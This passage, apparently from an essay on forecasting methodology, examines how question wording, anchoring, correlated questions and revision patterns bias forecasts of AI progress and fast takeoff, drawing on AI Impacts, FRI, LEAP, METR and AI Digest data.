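An organiser who recruits forecasters for their habit of small revisions should let them revise often, because changes of five points can add up to a large revision when made weekly but not when made once a year. A forecaster who has written down in advance how far a major event would move the forecast, and then moves it much less when the event happens, should explain what has changed.

### How wording moves AI forecasts

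In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Sarma and colleagues give the medians as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. If machines can do every task, it's hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable.

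What respondents considered before answering may explain some of the gap. The researchers who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a very hard job could have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Connacher Murphy of FRI offers a different defence in his exchange with Bouchard, saying people can reasonably dispute that occupations are the same as tasks.

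The question's wording affected the forecasts more than a year of striking AI news did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. A reader who compared the first survey's date for occupations with the second survey's date for tasks would see a shift of 117 years.

The way a question is asked can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. Those asked for probabilities tended to give later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years within a single definition.

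Tversky and Kahneman had found a related effect. One group chose values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond each value. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the truth did not lie beyond them. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's task, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. Neither format gave accurate probabilities. The truth lay beyond the first group's values 24% of the time, and events to which the second group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

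Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who give odds start from an even chance and adjust too little. That would make AI forecasts more spread out without changing the date at which someone sees a 50% chance, so something else must be making the dates later. Until someone finds the cause, an organiser can give each question format to a random half of the panel and publish both medians.

Estimates of very small probabilities are far more sensitive to format. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the public estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

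FRI both changed the format and added examples, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A percentage box may draw people to familiar small numbers like 1 and 5, and the lightning example may draw them to tiny ones. Replying to Bouchard, Murphy said this difficulty with measuring low probabilities is different from framing in general, and that LEAP includes framing tests whose results FRI would share.

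His distinction is useful for takeoff panels. A format that turns 5% into 1 in 15 million among the public probably won't change an expert's 20% forecast of faster AI progress nearly as much. But the superforecasters in the METR and FRI pilot gave extreme social events less than 0.5%, and the format could change forecasts that low by a lot. Asking some of them for "1 in X" would show how firmly they hold their estimates.

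Bouchard also argued that LEAP's scenarios could anchor even sophisticated panellists.

### Testing a panel with random dates

A panel can run its own version of the wheel of fortune. Before asking when AGI will arrive, the organiser asks a random half of the panellists whether it will come before or after 2030. The other half get the same question with 2060. Everyone then gives a best guess for the year. Suppose the medians are 2038 and 2050. The anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the dates shown:

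(2050 − 2038) ÷ (2060 − 2030) = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4

An index of 0 means the dates had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the dates did. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment gives an index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36, so this panel would be slightly easier to move with a date than their participants were with the wheel. The averages from the water question give an index of 0.24.

A small panel can't measure the index well. If individual answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, the rough 95% intervals around 0.4 are:

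| Panellists in each half | Interval for the index |
|---|---|
| 9 | −0.18 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

With 18 people, as in the METR and FRI pilot, the test would tell the organiser almost nothing.

The organisers should tell panellists that a computer picked their date at random. Otherwise panellists might reasonably think the organisers chose 2060 because informed people favour it, and moving towards an expert's number can be good judgement. The organisers should also have a third group that sees no date, and use that group's median as the panel's forecast. If that median is 2040, the early date made the median forecast two years earlier and the late date made it ten years later.

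The anchoring index should use logarithms for speed-ups, because forecasters think about speed-ups in multiples. Suppose half the panel considers whether automated research would make progress more or less than 2 times as fast, and the other half considers whether it would be more or less than 20 times as fast. If their median estimates are 3 and 6 times, the estimates differ by a factor of 2 and the anchors by a factor of 10. The index is then log 2 ÷ log 10, or 0.30.

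A panel with a low index can still have status-quo bias, because the present state of the world and any famous forecast are anchors that every panellist has already seen. The organiser can test for this bias with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method of changing which option is the default. For example, the organiser tells every panellist that the time horizon is twelve hours and doubles every 3.2 months. Half the panellists start from twelve hours and explain any change they expect, while the other half start from the trend and explain any departure from it. If their medians for next year are 30 hours and 120 hours, the fourfold difference comes from the starting point, since both groups had the same information.

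### When continuity is the best forecast

A low forecast of fast takeoff can still be right. Most things don't change much from one month to the next, and most predicted revolutions don't happen on time. If 100 technologies once seemed about to transform the economy within ten years and three of them did, 3% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one. Exponential trends also end. The cost of solar power rose in early 2021 when one of its main materials became expensive, and Gambhir told Quartz that prices could hit a floor.

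A base rate depends on which cases the forecaster treats as similar. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier inventions will find few that transformed growth quickly, while one who compares next year's time horizon with the past two years will find rapid doubling. Both are assuming continuity. Forecasters should explain their choice of cases and check whether another reasonable comparison gives a very different answer. Earlier inventions could not do the research that improved them, so they may be a poor guide to automated research but still a good guide to how slowly hospitals buy equipment.

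How forecasters respond to new evidence helps show whether their estimates reflect a sound base rate or a bias. Suppose Ruth starts with a 5% chance that a feedback loop in AI research is under way. She then learns that benchmark scores at Anthropic have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this if the loop had begun and a 15% chance if it hadn't, because better tools could give a one-off lift. The evidence is four times as likely with the loop as without it, so her odds should rise from 5:95 to 20:95, or about 17%.

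If Ruth moves to 17%, she still expects no loop, and she has no bias to correct. If she accepts the 60% and the 15% but stays at 5%, she is giving the evidence too little weight. If she stays at 5% because she thinks a one-off lift was just as likely to produce the result, she and the organiser have found where they disagree. They can then look for data on whether the speed-up continues after the new tools have spread.

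## Scoring settled forecasts for errors in one direction

Ruth could miss a single question through bad luck, but if she habitually expects too little change, her misses should mostly fall on the same side once many of her forecasts have settled. A forecaster thinks each outcome is equally likely to land above or below their median, so over many unrelated questions about half the outcomes should land on each side.

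The organiser first decides which side of each forecast counts as more progress, such as the high side for a test score or the low side for the price of hydrogen. If forecasts on 20 unrelated questions are sound, 15 or more outcomes will land on the same side only about 4% of the time. With four questions, all four will land on the same side one time in eight, so that result is only weak evidence that the forecasts err in one direction.

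Yes-or-no questions have no median, so the organiser adds up the probabilities instead. If a panel gives each of five events a 20% chance, one of them should happen on average. When forecasters give probabilities for the full range of outcomes, the organiser can look up the probability they gave to progress being at least as great as it turned out to be. For sound forecasts, that probability averages about 50%.

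### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

FRI has scored 38 questions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in all, probably because it treats each forecast date as a separate question. Four of the settled questions were about AI's results on hard tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
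|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than expected on all four. If we read each figure as the chance of at least this much progress, both averages are well below 50%, and the superforecasters' average is much lower than the other.

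Multiplying the superforecasters' four figures gives about 1 in 32,000. That sounds damning, but the product of four probabilities is small even when the forecasts are good. Four forecasts of 50% multiply to 6%. A fairer measure is how often four sound, unrelated forecasts would give a product this small or smaller. If the product is P and L is −ln P, the chance is:

P × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6)

This is 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts, so the experts' four misses could easily be bad luck even if the questions were unrelated.

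The questions were closely related, however, because all four depended on how much better language models would get at reasoning. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw two equally likely futures. In one, a new training method works and AI scores above the forecaster's median on all four tests. In the other, the method fails and AI scores below the median on all four. The forecaster's medians are sound, yet there is an even chance that all four outcomes will be above them. If the questions were unrelated, the chance would be 1 in 16.

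A standard formula estimates how many unrelated questions a set of *n* related ones is worth, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between them:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between the four AI questions is 0.8, together they provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as 1.6, and adding more questions of the same kind would never raise that above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between these four, but two of them are about mathematics competitions, which suggests that those two are correlated.

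The links also affect how confident readers can be about which group to trust. The experts gave the four outcomes, taken together, about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who started with no preference between the groups would become 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI. If the four questions count as one, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1, and the reader should be about 75% sure.

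### Milestones that arrive early settle first

The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and scoring such questions can be biased because they settle only when the event happens. If AI had needed until 2035, the question would still be open, and nobody could yet count the forecast as too fast.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a median date of 2035, and all ten forecasts are sound. By 2025, one milestone has probably arrived. The list of settled questions then contains only that forecast, which was ten years too late. A reader might conclude that the forecaster always predicts dates that are too late, because the other nine milestones haven't happened and so aren't on the list.

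Including the open questions fixes this. The forecaster gave each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and so expected one to arrive. One did, so there is no error to explain. For the tournament, this means adding up the probabilities that participants gave to *every* AI milestone by 2025 and comparing the sum with the number reached.

Many forecasting questions ask for the best score reached by a fixed date, and they settle on that date whether the score is high or low. Because the best score so far can only rise, a median forecast is known to be too low as soon as the record passes it, but it can't be known to be too high until the deadline. News stories about forecasts that are still open will therefore mostly report underestimates.

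### LEAP's early results

The median expert in LEAP expected AI to reach 33% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The top quarter of superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

GPT-5.2 reached that score by solving only five of 15 problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average, the median expert's forecast for 2026, would have about a 5% chance of solving at least five. But the question counts the best result from any model. If ten such models tried the set and their results were independent, the chance that at least one solved five or more would be 39%. Real models share some strengths, so the true chance is probably between 5% and 39%.

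A commenter under the institute's post adds that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the three that AI systems had already solved. This comparison is strict, because one model that solves five problems is more useful than four models that each solve one. Still, a jump from one problem to five is weak evidence of a general error.

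LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizons is harder to judge. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to these forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

The final value depends on what METR manages to measure. In August, the May figure was still the newest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which had no results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a question relies on one organisation's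 measurements and that organisation can't keep up, a forecast that was much too low can look accurate.

Mythos Preview's measured time horizon is 3.1 hours, but its true horizon could be on either side of the median. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in estimated task lengths make 80% time horizons look too short, and that they should perhaps be raised by 20%. METR is very unsure of that figure and can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%. A 20% correction would give Mythos Preview a horizon of 3.7 hours, above every group's median.

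Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the whole scale exaggerates what AI can do, comparing time horizons estimated from general capability scores with internal data from AI companies. Judging by the multiples Naam gives, the estimates had reached roughly six to nine hours by autumn 2026. But on real research tasks inside the companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on those that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The experts' 3.4 hours could therefore be too low by half on METR's scale and about 13 times too high for OpenAI's daily work.

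Part of that gap arises because METR times its tasks using people who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. The comparison still matters to anyone using these forecasts to judge automated research, because underestimating AI's benchmark scores is a different error from underestimating its usefulness to researchers.

The same proportional increase in task length also seems to add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expected task length to double steadily would have seen AI move quickly through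 the 2-to-30-minute range and concluded that the forecast was too slow, when progress was fast because those tasks were similarly difficult.

LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs.

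Scoring this only as a yes-or-no question would show nothing wrong. The forecast gave the proof a 60% chance, so the squared-error penalty is 0.16 whether the proof came in 2026 or 2040. But the timing was surprising. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% a year, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put less than that on the first year. The proof's early arrival was therefore about as surprising as the superforecasters' miss on MMLU. However, this question settled early because AI reached the milestone, so a fair score would also include the LEAP milestones that AI hasn't reached.

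### Climate technology fell short

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected too much progress in two climate technologies:

| 2024 outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The same people who underestimated AI overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32 or 60, so a general habit of expecting too little change can't explain both errors.

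These results also weaken the case for preferring the experts' view of AI. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Perhaps they understood AI better, or perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own field and this happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. The overall scores don't show which explanation is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were almost equally accurate across the short-run questions.

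### A survey that nearly got the benchmarks right

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had learned of it through the site's newsletter or social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group had a far more aggressive view of AI than LEAP's experts. Epoch AI compared the medians with what had happened by the end of the year. The last column below divides the actual gain by the predicted gain:

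| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
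| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |

Four of the five benchmark scores were above the median forecast, but this is weak evidence that the panel leaned towards pessimism. Two of the four almost matched the median, and even if the forecasts were sound, at least four of five unrelated outcomes would fall on the same side of their medians 38% of the time. An organiser should report the size of each miss as well as its direction.

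Forecasters could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges were also good for the five benchmarks, where 70% to 87% of them contained the answer, depending on the benchmark. For revenue, only 58% did.

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% as the survey was starting, which makes the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts less impressive. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The near-perfect final median came partly from combining the two groups.

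An outdated figure explains some of the revenue error. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Because many respondents mentioned two- to threefold growth, Epoch puts the corrected forecast at no more than $19.2 billion. Most of the gap remains with either correction because revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure and the unexpectedly fast growth both made the forecast too low.

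Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Together, these imply an average of 1.55 raised ratings, but OpenAI raised all three. With these probabilities, all three increases would occur about 12% of the time if they were independent, and more often if they tended to happen together.

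On the weapons question, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat. But the rating could also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 did. Epoch connects the miss to a 2025 FRI study of biological risk, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help. Forecasters therefore expected too little of AI in biology as well as in mathematics and coding.

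### From slower programmers to faster research

The forecasts most relevant to an intelligence explosion are about how much AI speeds up the people who build it. In the first well-known test of such forecasts, a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Experts had expected the tools to make the programmers faster, but they took longer with them.

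If an organiser had scored only that trial, the panel would have seemed to overestimate AI. The tools then improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described new data on how AI *accelerates* software developers. In November, METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

This time forecasters had expected too little acceleration. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times, so Greenblatt's highest figure equals METR's lowest.

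The size of the miss depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's rough estimate is 80%, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If AI caused only a third of it, AI alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast, and Greenblatt's upper figure would be right. Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

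Outsiders can't settle the argument, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

The programmer trial and the Anthropic study measured different things. A person can take longer on one task with AI while a company makes faster progress by running thousands of AI agents at once. The two results therefore don't cancel out, and a panel should forecast both.

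### Two rules that beat most forecasters

To judge the accuracy of the tournament's participants, FRI compared them with two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no such evidence for the trend formula.

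FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The winners would differ on other questions. On the AI Digest survey, for example, a rule that predicts no change would have done worse than the median forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but better on public opinion.

The trend rule has a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose the trend. When LEAP's panellists forecast the 80% time horizon in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Simple rules would have given very different values for the end of the year:

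| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Doubling about every 7 months, as from 2019 to 2025 | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months, as AI 2027 assumed | 5.5 hours |
| Doubling every 3.2 months, as Anthropic's models did at 50% success | 9.2 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours matches an extrapolation of the oldest and slowest trend. If METR's final figure is close to six hours, a formula will have been more accurate than the panel, but only one that used recent data.

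A fast takeoff is also the event on which both rules would fail. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeoff a 0% chance every year and another gives it 10%. In each of the first nine years, no takeoff happens, so under squared error the first forecaster gets no penalty and the second gets 0.01. In the tenth year, a takeoff begins, and the penalties are 1 for the first forecaster and 0.81 for the second. The first forecaster's total is now 1.00, which is worse than the second's 0.90.

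### Does short-run accuracy identify the right long-run view?

FRI found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the tournament's settled questions about 2024 and 2025 and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use that accuracy to decide whose views about 2100 deserve more weight. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

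This is weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so they differed little in skill, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

Ruth and Omar expect AI to progress at the same pace until the end of 2031, when Omar thinks AI systems will take over AI research. They will therefore score the same on any question about the pace of progress that settles before then. To tell them apart sooner, an organiser needs questions about earlier developments that Omar's reasons imply, such as how much of a company's research AI will complete without help in 2029.

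Some of the tournament's remaining questions may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Because both groups considered the event unlikely, it would take about 26 unrelated questions like this one, all settling as "no", to cancel out a single "yes".

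### How far to adjust a takeoff forecast

The settled questions give some reason to doubt low forecasts for AI, especially those from superforecasters and those about tests that a computer can grade. They give less reason to doubt low forecasts of AI's effect on real work. OpenAI's agents still fail on more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

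A rough calculation shows how little the tournament should move a forecast of takeoff. In the METR and FRI pilot, the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 was 8% and the experts' was 20%. A reader who trusts both groups equally would say 14%. If the four AI surprises count as one, they favour the experts by 3 to 1, and the reader's estimate rises to 17%. Counting them as four unrelated surprises would raise it to almost 20%. (The pilot had different participants, so even this assumes that experts and superforecasters carry the same habits from one panel to the next.)

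A forecaster who goes above 20% needs a reason to think both groups are too low. The experts' average of 25% on the four AI outcomes is a weak reason, since a single miss of that size is common. METR's finding at Anthropic is more directly relevant because it concerns the speed of research itself. A forecaster who expected a 1.2-fold speed-up in 2026 and now accepts METR's 1.9 should revisit every later step of the forecast that used the old figure.

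If a panel's forecasts of AI progress are so low that 70% of outcomes land above the median, the organiser needs about 47 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Forty-seven benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 would provide only as much information as fewer than two unrelated questions. The organiser should therefore spread the questions across things with different causes, such as chip production, the efficiency of training algorithms, hiring at AI companies, hospital purchases and the number of robots in factories. Each question should have a fixed date and a stated direction, and the organiser should publish the full list before the first one settles.

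## Testing whether forecasts fit together and whether revisions are predictable

Few questions about fast takeoff will resolve soon enough to show whether a panel's forecasts were too low. But an organiser doesn't have to wait for outcomes to check whether the forecasts follow two rules of probability. A panellist's overall forecast has to agree with their conditional forecasts, and panellists shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move on average.

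### Do the overall and conditional forecasts agree?

If AI progress accelerates, it will do so either with or without AI having succeeded at month-long research projects. A forecaster's overall chance of acceleration therefore has to equal:

(chance of success × chance of acceleration with it) + (chance of no success × chance of acceleration without it)

In the METR and FRI pilot, the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration was 8% overall and 18% if AI did better than human researchers on such projects. If one person gave both answers, they would be consistent only if she thought AI was at most 44% likely to do better, because 8 ÷ 18 is about 0.44. If she thought it was 60% likely, that case alone would contribute 0.60 × 18%, or 10.8%, which is more than her overall 8%.

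The experts' medians were 20% and 20.5%. The table shows what each pair of answers implies about acceleration *without* success:

| Chance of success | If the answers are 8% and 18% | If the answers are 20% and 20.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 19.7% |
| 60% | Impossible | 19.3% |
| 90% | Impossible | 15.5% |

A single person who gave the experts' answers would have to be almost sure that AI will succeed by 2027, as the question supposed, or think that success would hardly change the chance of acceleration. Near-certainty would be a bold view, because METR wrote only that AI might match researchers on such projects "in under a decade" if trends held. It would also be odd to think success matters so little, since the experts thought acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace researchers.

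### Why medians can break the rule

No expert need hold either view, because the medians for different questions can come from different people. Here are three invented forecasters whose medians match the superforecasters' 8% and 18%:

| | Chance of success | Acceleration with success | Acceleration without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Ben | 70% | 18% | 2% | 13.2% |
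| Carl | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Median | 70% | 18% | 1% | 8% |

Each person's answers fit together exactly, but the medians don't. The first three medians imply an overall chance of 12.9%, while the median overall forecast is 8%. A reader who applied the 44% limit to this panel would conclude that it doubts AI will succeed, even though two of its three members think success is likely. The averages don't fit together either, since the average answers imply an overall chance of 14.3% and the average overall forecast is 9.0%.

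Organisers should therefore check each panellist's answers separately. FRI's full write-up of the pilot covers how individual participants changed their forecasts under each supposition. A complete check also needs each panellist's probability that the supposition will come true.

### What a mismatch can reveal

In their survey of economists' forecasts, Karger and Kuusela (2026) and their co-authors invited economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent to reconsider them. They then dropped any answers in which the overall forecast still lay outside the range of the person's own scenario forecasts. For economic growth, this left 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who had not had the chance to revise.

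Correcting the economists' inconsistent answers barely changed the results. Their median growth forecast for 2030 stayed at 2.5% overall and fell from 3.5% to 3.3% in the rapid scenario, so the inconsistencies had not lowered the original median forecasts.

The survey's check on weighted averages was very loose. It would have flagged an overall growth forecast of 2.5% only if the scenario forecasts implied growth above 15% or below −10%. Some looseness was necessary because the weighted-average rule is exact for probabilities but not for median growth rates. A small chance of a boom, for example, may not change the median at all.

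When probabilities don't fit together, at least one of them is wrong, but you can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. Suppose Lena puts success at 60%, and acceleration at 18% with success and 1% without it. These answers imply an overall chance of acceleration of 11.2%, yet she said 8%. If she responds by raising the 8%, her original forecast was too low by her own reasoning. She might instead lower her estimate of success to 40%, which implies an overall chance of 7.8% and leaves her forecast almost unchanged.

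If most panellists resolve the mismatch by raising their overall forecast, that is some evidence of underweighting. But people also tend to overestimate the chance of a whole chain of events when they consider each step, so the detailed answers might be wrong instead. The organiser can test this by asking about events in the next year both ways and checking which answers were closer to what happened.

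Passing the consistency test is little evidence that a forecast is accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives success a 1% chance, and gives acceleration a 1% chance if success occurs and a 0% chance if it doesn't. An overall forecast of 0.01% for acceleration is consistent with those estimates but may still be badly wrong.

### Why nobody should expect to revise upwards

Suppose Omar gives a fast takeoff by 2040 a 30% chance but says he expects to give it 40% next year. If he has good reason to expect that, he should say 40% now. His forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts he might make next year, weighted by how likely he is to make each one. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

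Ruth's response to the news about Anthropic's benchmark scores shows how it works. She had given a feedback loop a 5% chance and thought the news 60% likely with a loop and 15% without one, which makes it 17.25% likely overall. Hearing it would take her to 17.4%, and not hearing it would take her down to 2.4%:

(0.1725 × 17.4%) + (0.8275 × 2.4%) = 5%

Ruth can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, but she can expect it to fall most of the time, because there was an 83% chance that the news wouldn't come. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that long runs of revisions in one direction are therefore poor evidence of irrationality. Such runs are especially common for questions about whether something will happen by a certain date.

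Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeoff has a 5% chance of starting in each of the next ten years. The chance that one starts within those ten years is 40%. It falls to 37% after one year without a takeoff, and to 23% after five. There is a 60% chance that no takeoff happens, in which case the forecast falls every year for ten years even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

Forecast dates drift too. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 6.6 years. If it hasn't arrived after a year, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the forecast date has moved one year later. An organiser testing for bias should therefore look at the average size of changes in probabilities, not at how often a date moves.

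### AI's importance by 2040

One LEAP question suits this test well because panellists forecast the same quantity twice, about nine months apart. It uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average expected level among people who answered both times:

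| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most individuals changed little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as this one (roughly 40 rises to 29 falls) would occur about 23% of the time.

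The institute also reports that the share of experts whose most likely level was 8 grew from 38% to 53%. This share can make the change look bigger than +0.20 does, because someone who gives level 7 a 35% chance and level 8 a 34% chance can switch after moving two percentage points from level 7 to level 8.

The averages rose in all three groups, but this does not by itself show that the panel had been underrating AI, because everyone had seen the same nine months of AI progress. Suppose that in 2025 every panellist thought new AI systems were equally likely to impress or disappoint, and would have raised their forecast by 0.2 levels in one case and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. Those forecasts would have been sound, yet they would all have risen together if the systems then impressed.

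Adding more panellists doesn't help much in that case. If the correlation between people's revisions is only 0.1, 264 people provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two independent people.

Because the forecasts rose, the organiser could usefully ask the experts whether they expect to raise them again by the next survey. Anyone who expects, on average, to raise their forecast should raise it now. If the forecasts kept rising by 0.2 levels every nine months until 2040, they would reach nearly 12, above the scale's maximum of 10.

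### Forecasters who changed their dates

A few individuals have published forecasts for long enough to show how they revise. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
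|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 2070, then 2050, 2030 and 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 |
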